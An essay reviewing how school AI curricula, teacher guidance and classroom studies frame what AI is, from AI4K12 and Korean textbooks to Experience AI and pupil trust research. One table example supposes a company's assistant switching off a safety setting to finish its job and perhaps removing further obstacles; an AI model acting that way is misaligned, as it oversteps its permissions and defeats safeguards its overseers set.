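AI4K12 organises its guidelines around "Five Big Ideas": perception, representation and reasoning, learning, natural interaction, and societal impact. It covers each idea in four age bands from kindergarten to grade 12. The statement for the second idea is "Agents maintain representations of the world and use them for reasoning." This sentence is unusual for school guidelines because it describes agents as maintaining and using representations, and doesn't mention people.

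The statement uses only part of the agent frame, though, because it describes AI as having something like knowledge but not goals or actions. In computer science courses, an agent is usually anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, so a thermostat qualifies. The topics under the second idea suggest the same technical meaning. Pupils learn about data structures, feature vectors and state spaces, which are maps of the situations a problem can lead to, and about algorithms that search these spaces. A chess program that searches a state space for a winning position has a goal in Dennett's sense, and the lesson shows how the program pursues it. Pupils who learned this well could take both the intentional and the design stance towards the same machine, which seems a better preparation than either alone.

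The other ideas are less consistent. The third describes machine learning as statistical inference that finds patterns in data, which makes AI sound like a procedure. But in the fourth, AI4K12 writes that "intelligent agents" need many kinds of knowledge to interact naturally with people, and the topics include common sense, emotion and the philosophy of mind. The fifth is that AI can affect society in positive and negative ways, but AI4K12 doesn't mention who would be responsible for these effects.

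AI4K12's more recent teaching material tends to focus on how AI works. Its *Activity Resource Guides for Teaching Artificial Intelligence in K-12* (2022) gained a guide to a Markov chain demonstration in November 2024 and one on diffusion in August 2025. A Markov chain can generate text by choosing each word according to how often it follows the previous one. Diffusion models make images by removing noise step by step. Both guides show pupils how a machine can produce convincing output without understanding it, and neither has much to do with AI agents that take actions.

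The 2017 CSTA standards introduce AI only in the last two years of school, in a set of standards for pupils who go beyond the basics. Pupils should describe how AI "drives many software and physical systems", and write an algorithm that plays a game against a person or solves a problem. The word "drives" makes AI sound more like an engine than a mind.

In the Chinese content list, an agent is a product. Agents based on large language models appear alongside expert systems and robots as types of AI, and pupils study how agents relate to the underlying models. Older pupils may build one by connecting a language model to a store of documents. According to the Australian Department of Education's summary, the 2025 guide has junior high pupils build simple agents too. Of the three meanings, this is the most up to date, and the one AI companies use now. Pupils who build an agent will at least know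 that somebody chose its instructions and permissions, but the teacher decides whether they also test what it does when it meets a restriction.

### Agents in the first chapter, data in the last

Korea's 2020 elective is the clearest case of a government introducing the concept of an intelligent agent near the start of a course. The first of its four areas, on understanding AI, had two key concepts, "AI and society" and "AI and agent". Under the second, pupils learned what an intelligent agent is, what it does and how it relates to AI.

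*Analyzing the Alignment* tests whether eight Korean textbooks from 2021, each about 200 pages long, followed the curriculum. Researchers used software to extract roughly 6,000 to 14,000 nouns, verbs and other content words from each book, then compared the most common ones with the official learning elements. By page count, the unit on what AI is took up 13 to 18 percent of each book, and the unit on social impact took up 13 to 21 percent. Most of the rest covered data and how AI works.

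The word counts show that the publishers adopted the concept of an agent. In the unit on what AI is, "agent" is among the four most common words in every book. It appears 333 times in that unit across the eight books, exactly half as often as "AI". Words such as "behavior" and "environment" are common in several books, and one uses "goal" 15 times, as would be expected if the books explained agents in the computer science sense.

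The vocabulary changes in the last unit, on social impact, where "agent" is not among the twenty most common words in any of the eight books. "Data" (371 appearances) and "bias" (219) are in the top twenty of all eight. Pupils apparently learned what AI is mainly through the agent frame and what can go wrong with it mainly through the mirror frame. A course can include the agent frame without connecting it to any danger, which may be the most useful result for anyone interested in the link between mental models and fears.

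The researchers' other methods complicate this a little. To find the words distinctive to each book, they used TF-IDF, a score that multiplies a word's frequency by ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of books and *n* the number that contain the word. A word in all eight books therefore scores zero. "Weapon" scores 7.85 in one book's social impact unit and 4.9 in another's, which matches eight and five appearances of a word found in three of the eight books (8 × ln(8/3) ≈ 7.85). So a few pupils did read about AI and weapons, a danger in which an AI system's actions matter a great deal. "Control" is not among the twenty most common or the ten most distinctive words in any book's social impact unit.

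The researchers also ran a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together. In one book it placed "agent" in the same group as "bias", "society" and "ethics", so the vocabulary of the first and last units overlapped to some extent. Word counts can't show what a textbook's author wrote about agents, because a sentence warning against treating them as people would add to the total like any other. The books also predate ChatGPT, and publishers may have made different choices for the revised curriculum.

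### Which harms, and whose job

India's syllabus for classes 11 and 12 has two units on values, one about ethical decisions and one about awareness of bias. The rest covers mathematics, data analysis, classification, "storytelling" with data and a final project. Bias is the only specific harm in the headings. Pupils would probably look for its cause in a dataset, which is reasonable given how many of their lessons are about working with data.

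The Chinese list of harms is the longest. The Jixi Education Bureau suggests lessons on privacy, biased algorithms, opaque systems, liability, rising unemployment, the digital divide, dependence on technology and a flood of AI-generated data. It also suggests teaching how to govern AI through personal ethics, law, self-regulation by industry and public participation. The 2025 guide also emphasises the nation. Senior high pupils consider AI's effects on national security and examine "AI sovereignty", roughly a country's ability to develop and run its own AI.

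Another Chinese document, the 2017 standard, comes closest to describing a danger from AI itself. Senior high pupils who take its AI module should recognise "dialectically" that AI can bring both massive value and a potential threat to the future development of human societies. "Dialectically" is the usual term in Chinese schools for seeing both sides of a matter. The wording presents AI as the source of a threat to society as a whole. But the standard then turns to complying with norms and laws, so its remedy is for people to behave properly.

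*AI Education Policy* (2026) compares official guidance on AI in schools from American states and from the authorities in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The paper treats these documents as cultural texts that shape how people think AI should be trusted and limited. The researchers identified recurring themes by repeatedly labelling and regrouping passages. Their results are preliminary.

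American and British guidance both describe AI as an opportunity and a risk, and nearly all of the guidance discusses fairness and access. American states write more about innovation, preparation for work and the duties of institutions, and several worried early on about cheating. British authorities write more about protecting children and their data. Nearly every American state mentions AI literacy, but some use the term to mean technical skill and others ethical judgement or digital citizenship. A few include it in existing computer science standards.

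When the worry is cheating, the pupil is seen as the likely wrongdoer, and when it is child protection, she is seen as the likely victim of a product or a company. The AI system isn't seen as the cause in either case. This comparison covers guidance, most of it on use, so it can't replace an analysis of curricula. The American documents date from 2023 and 2024, before the executive order. The researchers sorted passages by theme, so their results don't show whether a state's officials wrote "students use AI" or "AI decides".

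### Where the safety of the systems comes in

Chinese policy documents use some terms associated with concerns about losing control of AI. In the 2026 plan, the Chinese Ministry of Education wants developers to strengthen the "value alignment" of AI models for education and promises to ensure the "controllability" of AI applications. Its *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) also includes a principle of safety and controllability.

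These words probably mean something else here. The promise about controllability appears in the same sentence as a campaign to replace pirated software. The Jixi call pairs "controllable" with approved domestic platforms, so the concern seems to be whether the authorities control the product. The translators note that the Chinese word for "safety" also means "security". The plan links value alignment to a review meant to keep generated content healthy and positive. Some of these measures, especially monitoring and emergency response, could still make it easier to correct or stop a system, but the plan treats them as tasks for officials and developers, not as a subject for lessons.

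England draws a similar line between products and lessons. In product safety expectations published in January 2025, the Department for Education asks suppliers to filter harmful content, monitor use and resist users' attempts to get round safeguards. These expectations cover how AI systems behave, but the concern about safeguards is that pupils will get round them, not that the software will.

The Chinese guide to generative AI contradicts itself much as the AILit Framework does when it calls AI both a "tool" and a "creative partner". Its first principle treats technology "as a tool". Later, it describes intelligent agents as teaching assistants and "study partners" that take part in group discussions and help to assess pupils' writing. Pupils may confide their anxieties to an AI assistant and be comforted by it, under the supervision of teachers and parents. A child who does this regularly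 is also learning something about what AI is, and the experience may shape the child's view more than the information technology syllabus does.

### What happens in the classroom

Newspaper reports describe some lessons, usually good ones. 黄 and 李 (2025), in *北京市全域推进人工智能通识教育 首批一百六十套课程资源覆盖全学段*, describe fifth-graders in a Beijing school who pull faces at a camera and watch AI label them happy, surprised or angry. In another school, pupils typed sentences about a naughty kitten and got a picture of it, and a teacher used AI to make textbook characters move and talk to the class. Visits to a few classrooms cannot show what 1.83 million pupils experience.

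Some schools may not teach about AI at all. In its 2026 blue book on AI education, written with AI assistance, AI-SLI cites American surveys by the research organisation RAND in which more than 80 percent of students reported that their teachers had never explicitly taught them how to use AI for schoolwork. By spring 2025, about 45 percent of principals had a school or district policy on AI. The survey questions were about using AI, so lessons on what AI is could be rarer or more common.

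Even the Beijing lesson could leave pupils with different ideas of what AI is. A girl who sees the screen label her face "angry" may conclude that AI understands feelings, or that it compares the shape of her eyebrows with those in thousands of labelled photographs. Her conclusion depends a good deal on what her teacher says next.

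## What are teachers told to say about AI?

The most specific advice for teachers on what to say about AI is probably *The effects of anthropomorphisation on students' mental models of AI*, a two-page sheet from the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British charity that promotes computing education. It tells teachers to use "AI" as the name of a field, like "biology" or "cybersecurity", and not to say "an AI". They should call the thing on the screen an AI system, an application or a model, and replace "listens", "understands" and "creates" with "records", "analyses" and "generates". They should also mention the people involved, for example by saying that developers trained a system instead of saying that the system learned.

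"Analyses" is a slightly odd choice, since analysing is something people do, and the longer advice in the same sheet uses "processes" instead. An earlier post, the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *How anthropomorphism hinders AI education*, also advises against "see", "look", "recognise" and "make". Its writer admits that the staff are still training themselves to follow the advice. According to Computing at School, a British network of computing teachers, the Foundation's researcher Jane Waite told teachers that AI models are "just a tool we use that create output", although "create" is on the list of words to avoid.

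The Foundation's main reason is that pupils who don't yet have a firm mental model of AI may take human words for it literally. A pupil who believes that AI thinks may go on to credit it with emotions, intentions and a moral character, which the Foundation expects to intensify existing fears. The sheet also warns of a loss of agency, where people may feel they have little control over AI's part in their lives and defer to systems they consider smarter than themselves. The Foundation worries too that pupils will become attached to chatbots, which leaves them open to manipulation, or will see AI as magic and lose interest in how it works.

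The claim about fear matters most here because it links a mental model of AI to a perceived risk. The Foundation supports it with a 2024 essay by Adriana Placani on hype and fallacy in how people talk about AI. An essay can make the claim plausible but cannot test it.

### Three sentences, rewritten

The first row of this table condenses the Foundation's own rewritten description of a smart speaker. The other rows apply the Foundation's rules to the Beijing lesson with the camera and to the furniture company's assistant.

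| What a teacher might say | The same thing under the Foundation's rules |
|---|---|
| "The speaker listens to you and understands what you want." | "The speaker records your voice and sends the recording over the internet to a computer, which analyses it and predicts a response." |
| "The AI can see that you're angry." | "Developers trained this system on labelled photographs. It detects patterns in the image of your face and outputs the label 'angry'." |
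| "The AI switched off the safety setting so that it could finish the job." | "The application generated a command that disabled the safety setting." |

The sentence about the smart speaker improves most when rewritten. The word "listens" omits the fact that a recording leaves the house, so the longer version teaches pupils about a privacy risk as well as how the speaker works. The sentence about the camera also improves, because it raises the questions of who labelled the photographs and whether the labels were right.

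The rewritten sentence about the furniture company's assistant is worse because it leaves out "so that it could finish the job", the words that let a pupil predict that the assistant might remove the next obstacle as well. A teacher could say that the system was working towards a goal, which would keep the prediction without suggesting feelings. But the Foundation also advises teachers not to give an AI system "too much agency", and in the earlier post it groups "sentience or intention" together as the misconception to prevent. As in the AILit Framework, rules against anthropomorphism also remove much of the agent frame.

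Replacing the verbs doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation either. In the sheet's suggested description of a large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, the system compares the user's prompt with its training text. But training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model, and the model calculates its reply from those numbers without looking anything up in the training text. A pupil who learned the Foundation's version might think a chatbot works like a search engine.

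### Do human-like comparisons help beginners?

The Foundation accepts that human-like metaphors sometimes help pupils. It cites research by Tang and Hammer (2024) on the stories primary pupils tell to explain how things work in science. Waite's *Early research themes for teaching about AI*, a summary for teachers, draws on the same work to suggest that these metaphors may at first demystify AI for pupils who know little about it. People can also tell stories about a thing with human traits, and stories help them understand difficult ideas.

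The sheet judges whether to describe something as a person by how far it is from real intelligence. Treating the sea as a person may help a child learn about tides, but treating a monkey as a person leads to mistakes, since monkeys have minds that differ from ours. The Foundation puts AI with the monkeys because people present it as extremely close to human intelligence. This reasoning depends on what pupils already believe and hardly at all on what AI is. A child who hears that the sea wants to follow the moon knows that the sea wants nothing, but a child who hears that a chatbot wants to help may believe it. If so, describing AI as a person is riskiest for beginners, whom it was supposed to help, and fairly harmless for pupils who have already trained a simple model.

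The evidence against such comparisons is also indirect. Waite cites Druga and Ko (2021) for the finding that young children may see robots as peers or as less clever people, and may overestimate what the technology can do. She also cites work in which students held the AI responsible for its output instead of the people who owned, built or used it. These studies give good reasons to worry about children seeing AI as human-like. They don't establish that teachers cause this, because children also encounter AI products at home, and many of these products have names and voices and speak in the first person.

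Tang and Hammer studied science lessons, not lessons about AI. A randomised comparison of the two vocabularies would settle much of the argument. Waite herself concludes that schools need more research on what to teach about AI and how to teach it.

### What Experience AI teaches

The Foundation applies its advice in Experience AI, a free programme it developed with Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. The first lessons came out in April 2023. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Experience AI* describes a core unit of six lessons for pupils aged 11 to 14, with lesson plans, slides and videos. It also describes further lessons that schools can use separately.

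The Raspberry Pi Foundation's lessons combine the tool and mirror frames. *Why we’re taking a problem-first approach to the development of AI systems* says the lessons emphasise that computers are tools for solving problems. Pupils choose a problem and ask whether AI is the right tool for it before they train a model. They then write a model card, similar to a nutrition label on food, that states the model's purpose, accuracy and known limitations, such as bias in the data.

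As in the AILit Framework, pupils also compare systems that follow written rules with systems that learn from data. A programmer can write out the rules for winning at noughts and crosses, and anyone can trace why the program made a move. Waite wants pupils to accept that a data-driven system's answers may vary, that some will be wrong, and that nobody can yet trace the logic behind them. The programme's other message, in the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Experience AI Global impact report* (2026), is that AI systems are technologies "created and governed by people". People do create them, but governing them is harder when nobody can explain their decisions.

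By 16 February 2026, the programme had trained more than 30,000 educators through partner organisations in 38 countries. The Foundation trains representatives of these partners, who then train local teachers. It estimates that the teachers can reach 2.9 million young people, or roughly 97 each, but this is potential reach, not the number of pupils taught. Of 16,955 educators who answered a survey after the training, 93 percent agreed that it had increased their knowledge of AI concepts. They were judging their own progress just after a free course, so the figure is a better measure of satisfaction than of learning.

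Experience AI includes lessons on AI safety. Teachwire's *5 reasons to try… AI safety resources to navigate AI responsibly* lists three sessions, one of them called "AI and your data". Another Teachwire article on the series names two urgent questions: how to stop young people from finding or making harmful content with generative AI, and how to protect their data and intellectual property. Neither question is about losing control of AI, so "safety" here means roughly what it means in lessons about the internet, where the danger comes from content, companies and other users.

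The Foundation's careful wording can also get lost on the way to the classroom. In the impact report, John Pierce, a Kenyan primary teacher, says he now tells his pupils that AI is here "to work in collaboration with humans". The message is reassuring, but it presents AI as a colleague, and the Foundation printed it as a success story.

### An academy for using AI

The largest comparable programme in the United States, the National Academy for AI Instruction, starts from what AI can do for teachers. The American Federation of Teachers, a union with 1.8 million members, launched it in July 2025 with its New York affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers, and the AI companies Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy aims to train 400,000 educators, about a tenth of American teachers, in five years.

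UFT's *National Academy for AI Instruction* has listed more than 20 courses since September 2025. The topics include AI basics, special education, and the danger that pupils will let AI do their thinking. Teachers can earn badges in ethics and safety and in writing prompts for lesson planning, and the Academy promises to help them understand bias, data privacy and safeguards.

Some teachers are also trained to build agents. *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses* (Sparks, 2026) describes a session in March 2026 where about 50 teachers learned to make "agentic" tools. Some built agents that write letters to parents in the teacher's own style, following district and union guidelines. The worries in the report are about pupils' privacy, invented answers, and teachers forgetting details about families once an agent writes the letters, but none is about an agent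 working around its instructions.

The Academy's vocabulary would break the Foundation's rules. In the AFT's launch announcement, a teacher compares AI tools to "a best friend" who helps with communication, and a trainer calls AI both "a thought partner" and "a tool". On its *Partnerships* page, the National Academy for AI Instruction says it is working with Microsoft so that AI can be "a trusted ally in education". Teachers who pick up such phrases in training may well repeat them in class, though probably none of the people quoted would say that a chatbot has feelings.

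The two programmes also explain fear of AI differently. The Foundation thinks that human-like descriptions make people more afraid of it. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, told Sparks that the more people use AI, the less they fear using it. That may be true, but people who were never very afraid are also more likely to start using it. People can also become less nervous about a program without judging its dangers correctly.

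### Who pays

Google DeepMind paid to take Experience AI beyond its pilot, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, has paid for much of its expansion. Experience AI's newer supporters include the Broadcom and Infosys foundations. Google.org also funds free training for British teachers through the organisation Parent Zone, as the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Insights from a teacher trainer* explains. OpenAI is contributing $10 million of the Academy's five-year budget of $23 million, including $2 million in engineering help, computing access and technical guidance.

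The Academy's critics object to different things. In Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025), Kathleen Day, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins University's business school, argues that teachers who explain how they would use AI are giving companies valuable information. A Microsoft manager described this as an advantage, saying that companies would use teachers' feedback to improve their products. Trevor Griffey, who teaches labour studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that companies could use such deals to market their tools to students. Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney go further in firstfish's *An Uncomfortable Union*, arguing that nobody can use AI ethically.

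The union responds that teachers run the training, with limited help from the developers. Weingarten has also presented company money as a necessary investment at a time of federal cuts to education. *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) reports that by May 2026 she was saying the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum. They had been slower to accept the Academy's standards on safety and privacy, because they would have to change their products. In its AI plan, the union also wanted the federal government to develop teacher training independent of AI developers, which partly concedes the critics' point.

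Agreements with the companies followed. In September the AFT and Microsoft announced legally enforceable data protections that all American school districts could request from 1 November, according to *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft* (Merod, 2026). Anthropic signed a binding agreement in November, according to the AFT (2026). The preamble to the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) says that "Teachers are not beta testers", which answers Day fairly directly. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objects that the union signed the standard with a company that funds its academy.

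A contract can protect data more easily than it can protect a course's independence. A company can influence a course without editing it if the course mostly teaches people to use products like the company's own. Experience AI is less exposed to this problem because it teaches how models work. The Foundation also warns teachers that developers may have a vested interest in people seeing AI as human-like, a warning that a company selling chatbots is unlikely to have requested.

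Still, the problem-first post's example of a needlessly humanlike product is ChatGPT, which had seemed to flirt with a presenter and is made by OpenAI, a competitor of Google. The criticism is fair, but readers can't know whether the Foundation would have been as blunt about Google's own model, Gemini, which now powers the chatbot that answers teachers' questions on the Experience AI website. Google's name also matters to teachers. Kim Williams, head of computing at an English school, finds it "really reassuring" to have material from DeepMind and the Foundation, because she then knows she is giving pupils the right messages.

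### How ready teachers feel

The biggest survey is the OECD's Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS), which covered 280,000 educators in 55 education systems (OECD, *Results from TALIS 2024*). The OECD (2025) randomly selected about 200 schools in each country and 20 teachers in each school. On average, 36 percent of teachers used AI, and the share reached 75 percent in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (School News, *New Zealand teachers use AI more than most OECD countries*).

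Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, reports in its summary *Using Artificial Intelligence* that 75 percent of teachers who did not use AI said they lacked the knowledge and skills. About 64 percent of teachers did not use AI, so that 75 percent amounts to roughly half of all teachers. Among non-users, 48 percent thought teachers should not use AI in teaching. About 38 percent of all teachers had covered AI in their training during the previous year.

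These questions are about using AI, and a teacher can use a chatbot every day without understanding well what it is. The survey's definition would not have helped much, because it describes AI as computer models that do tasks "traditionally thought to involve human intelligence". The Foundation wants teachers to stop comparing AI to human intelligence.

A smaller American survey comes closer to measuring what teachers can explain. In *Building AI Literacy for Inclusion in STEM*, Britsch, Sullivan and colleagues analysed answers given between March and May 2026 by 552 people who worked in schools or out-of-school programmes. Half felt very or extremely comfortable helping young people think critically about AI and its limitations. But 28 percent were not at all comfortable teaching how developers train AI systems, and 23 percent were not at all comfortable explaining the differences between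 AI, machine learning and data. Many teachers could therefore follow the Foundation's rules about verbs but be unable to explain to a pupil what "generates" means.

About 37 percent of the teachers surveyed had received no training about AI, and only 11 percent had received more than eight hours. Of those with more than eight hours, 74 percent used AI frequently at work, against 16 percent of those with none. The training may not have caused this difference, since keen users may sign up for more courses. The AMD Foundation, the charitable arm of a chip maker, paid for the study. The researchers recruited many participants through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and added others from a commercial panel, so teachers interested in AI are probably over-represented. In a separate survey of 336 American educators by Youngstown State University, cited by Britsch and colleagues, 69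 percent were comfortable using AI for tasks such as planning and marking, but only 53 percent were comfortable teaching pupils to use it responsibly.

Teachers who feel comfortable with AI may still misunderstand it, and neither of the American surveys tested for misconceptions. Researchers know much more about teachers' confidence than about how teachers think AI works, so it is unclear how well the curriculum's account of AI reaches them. Teachers' passing remarks offer a few hints. Several in Britsch and colleagues' focus groups called AI a "thought partner". Jennifer Watters, who teaches third grade in New York and attended the Academy's session on agents, told Sparks that teachers must respect their pupils' privacy, and then asked, "do the AI abide by that, too?"

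The Foundation would object to both the plural and the verb in Watters's question, and would want her to ask instead whether the company follows the rules. That is worth asking, but a company can promise to follow a rule and still release a system that breaks it, so her question needs an answer too.

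## What do pupils think AI is, and do lessons change it?

Most children have used AI before a teacher explains it to them. *If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE* (2025) studied 37 American fifth-graders aged nine and ten. About three quarters had used a voice assistant such as Alexa, almost a quarter had used a chatbot, and only 5 percent had no direct experience of AI. Older pupils also hear about AI outside lessons. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 205 pupils at three schools about where they get information on AI. Social media was the most common source, named by 74 percent, while 36 percent named teachers. So teachers have to contend with ideas about AI that pupils already hold.

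### What children believe before a lesson

Before ChatGPT, researchers mostly asked children about robots and voice assistants. Children often attributed human qualities to these devices, but their views on whether the devices were alive varied with age and from study to study. In *Alexa, Can I Program You?*, Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng (2021) asked 47 American pupils aged 11 to 18 to rate Alexa on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, the pupils gave it 6.1 for being smarter than they were, 6.0 for friendliness and 5.3 for trustworthiness, but 4.2 for being human-like and only 2.9 for being alive. The most common rating for being alive was 1.

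*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Hoehl and others that older children were less inclined than younger ones to see machines as human, but more likely to trust the information machines gave them. Teaching children that machines aren't people may therefore not stop them trusting machines too much.

In *Ask Me Anything* (2025), researchers gave children a chatbot adapted to their age, then asked them how it answered their questions, and collected 31 questionnaires. The possible answers included that it searches the internet, and that clever people program answers into it and it also browses the internet. Neither of these mentions that a chatbot learns from text.

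Chinese middle-school pupils in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) treated AI mainly as a tool. They used chatbots to look things up and improve their writing for school, and the researchers saw little sign of the strong emotional trust that some media reports describe. But the study was about trust in learning, so a pupil who does homework with one chatbot and confides in another could easily have seemed to see AI only as a tool. The pupils also tended to overestimate their AI literacy, which is a reason to be careful with any survey that asks pupils how well they understand AI.

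Younger children behave differently, at least when the AI plays a toy. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), 76 American children aged seven to nine chose a favourite toy, set up a chatbot to speak as that toy, and talked to it. They mostly asked about its identity and what it knew, and sometimes tested its memory or their relationship with it. When the chatbot answered out of character, children usually corrected it or asked again, and few went back to change the settings.

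Correcting a toy by talking to it looks like what Dennett called the intentional stance, and changing its settings looks like the design stance. But the children may have talked to the toy because that is easier for a seven-year-old than editing a form. They had also invented its character, so a child who asks the toy its name may be playing rather than expressing a belief about what AI is.

*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies, published between 2022 and August 2025, of people under 18 using chatbots built on language models. It concludes that children can treat a chatbot as human-like even if its character is a fantasy creature, because coherent conversation is enough. When a conversation broke down, children sometimes explained the failure with a human story. The review also describes "dual consciousness", a conflict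 within a child's own view of what the chatbot is. A questionnaire on whether AI is a tool or a friend would record only one side of that conflict.

### Training a small language model

The clearest evidence that a short lesson can change how people explain AI comes from a Finnish study, *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026). Pope and Tedre draw conclusions for schools, but their participants were university students in a compulsory first-year computing course. These students were older than pupils and had chosen to go to university, so 13-year-olds might respond differently.

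The students used the Little Language Machine, the researchers' program for training a very small language model in a web browser. The learner chooses a model size and a collection of text, such as Shakespeare's works or children's stories. One version has 4 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At first the model produces random characters, but within minutes it usually produces fairly coherent text. The learner can stop training at any point and type a prompt to see how good the model has become.

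The activity took a week. Students first answered two short open questions about how and why language models sometimes produce text that is incorrect, implausible or nonsensical. For homework they trained models on different texts and recorded how the output changed, then answered the same questions again. The course had not yet covered machine learning. Altogether, 198 students did the first round of questions and the training, 222 did the second round, and 162 completed everything and agreed to take part in the research.

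Pope and Tedre sorted the answers by the kind of explanation each student gave. They say there were eight categories but list seven:

- problems with the training data
- deficiencies in how the model works, such as its reliance on prediction
- a bad prompt
- a failed search of the web
- faulty translation between English and Finnish
- a lack of human-type intelligence
- "hallucinations", the usual word for made-up answers

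Mentions of misconceptions, such as the ideas about web searches and translation, fell from 37 to 10. Mentions of training data rose from 20 to 62, and the share of students who gave that explanation rose from 13 to 38 percent. The significance test assumes that the two sets of answers came from different people, although the same 162 students answered twice. A change this large would probably still be significant in a test that accounted for this.

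It is less clear what the change means. Some of the "misconceptions" have become partly true, since many chatbots now search the web. They are also mistakes about how the technology works, so a fall in them doesn't show that students stopped thinking of AI as a person. Pope and Tedre report a shift away from describing the model as an autonomous or intelligent agent, but the figures 37 and 10 don't measure that shift.

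The new explanations can be wrong too. Students often wrote that the training data set was too small or the training too short. That fits the tiny models on their own laptops, which were trained on little text, but it is a poor explanation for commercial chatbots, which still make things up after training on an enormous amount of text. Some students may have assumed that commercial chatbots have the same limitations as the small models.

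Pope and Tedre had no comparison group, so they can't tell how many students would have changed their answers after a week of ordinary coursework and conversation. They didn't retest the students later or ask how far they trusted AI, what they feared from it or what rules they wanted. The study covers only how lessons affect adults' beliefs about AI over one week.

### Programming Alexa

Van Brummelen's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked pupils how they felt about an AI system as well as how they understood it. The 47 pupils who rated Alexa then spent five sessions of two and a half hours learning about AI and programming Alexa by joining blocks of code on the screen. They made it greet people and do sums, then built their own projects, including one that made memes. They also discussed AI ethics and how machine learning differs from following written rules.

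After pupils learned how Alexa worked, their average rating of its intelligence rose from 5.6 to 6.0, and their average rating of how close they felt to it rose from 3.0 to 3.5 on a separate scale. Van Brummelen and colleagues had expected pupils to think it less intelligent and less like a person. The researchers found no significant change in how friendly, alive, safe, trustworthy or human-like it seemed.

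After the workshop, the pupils used more computer science terms when describing AI in their own words, and fewer of them called it "like a human". Their wording moved closer to what the Raspberry Pi Foundation recommends to teachers, but their ratings of how human-like AI is stayed about the same.

The researchers suggest that pupils discovered Alexa was more complicated than they had thought, and that it may have felt closer because it now depended on their code. Both explanations seem plausible. Another possible reason is that pupils had just spent a week making Alexa do things they enjoyed, and people tend to grow fond of what they have built.

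*Learning Affects Trust* (Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results from a second set of workshops, held online for children and parents in eight countries. After two days of programming and discussion, participants saw conversational agents as slightly more like a friend and less like a co-worker. In about a quarter of the written answers, participants reported a change in trust, most often because they had learned where the agents get their information. People who had never learned about AI before trusted Alexa's answers more after programming it, while participants from countries such as the United States and Singapore rated it less competent.

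Other lessons have lowered trust. Van Brummelen and colleagues cite one study in which children trusted robots less after lessons on robots' effects on society, and another in which trust fell after children learned that robots run on programs. Ozturk and colleagues cite a study by Druga and Ko in which children trained their own machine learning models. The children became more sceptical of what devices could do and attributed more of the devices' behaviour to human programmers.

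One possible explanation is that pupils become more sceptical when a lesson shows them a system's limits, and more attached when it ends with something that works. This is still a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways, including the pupils' ages and the machines. A fairly easy test would be to have two groups program the same chatbot, with only one group spending the last hour trying to make it fail.

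Ozturk and colleagues ran something close to the second half of that experiment. Their 24 middle-school and 15 high-school pupils built chatbots on a platform that secretly made some answers wrong whenever a pupil's instructions were vague, so that pupils would meet plausible errors. Afterwards, pupils rated their understanding of AI much more highly. They also agreed slightly more with the statement "I sometimes treat AI chatbots as if they have human feelings or thoughts". The increase wasn't statistically significant in either age group, so it may be noise. But agreement didn't fall, even though the high-school course included a session on how AI doesn't really have feelings or opinions.

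That one statement is a rough measure. A pupil who has just learned about anthropomorphism may notice for the first time that she says "please" to a chatbot, and agree more strongly with the statement because the lesson worked. The statement also mixes thoughts with feelings. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) distinguishes seeing, hearing, knowing, feeling and deciding, which is more useful because a voice assistant does in some sense hear, but there is little reason to think it feels.

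In their 2026 review, Freire and colleagues write that greater technical understanding "does not necessarily produce less anthropomorphism". Their evidence for school-age learners is the week-long Alexa programming study, so the review isn't independent support for that study's result. They conclude that curricula should deal with anthropomorphism directly and not expect technical lessons to remove it. This is sensible advice, though the results for the high-school pupils who had a session on anthropomorphism are weak evidence that it may not be enough.

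### Trust in a questionnaire and trust in use

Pupils mean different things by trust. Middle-school pupils in Ozturk and colleagues' workshop built 34 chatbots for hobbies and fun, and designed ten of them to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy", including the one built to be wrong, because each did what it was meant to do. People trust tools in the same way. High-school pupils were more likely to connect trust with a chatbot being open about its limits. If a lesson moved pupils from the first meaning to the second, their scores on a survey of trust might fall, rise or stay the same.

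Watching what pupils do avoids some of this trouble. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, with practice in judging prompts and answers. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

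Pupils from the workshop accepted 52 percent of the poor prompts, compared with 67 percent in the other group. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent in the other group. Their final answers were a little better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

The questionnaires showed much less. Clerc and colleagues tested the workshop group on six measures, including trust, attitudes and fairness, before and after the lesson, and none changed reliably once they corrected for multiple tests. The scores also didn't predict how well a pupil handled the chatbot. So a lesson can apparently teach pupils to check a chatbot's answers without changing how much they say they trust it. The reverse must also be possible, where a pupil says after class that she no longer trusts AI but still accepts its next answer.

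Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a brief AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. The French pupils may have done better because they practised a routine of checking the prompt, checking the answer and asking again.

### Do lessons change what pupils worry about?

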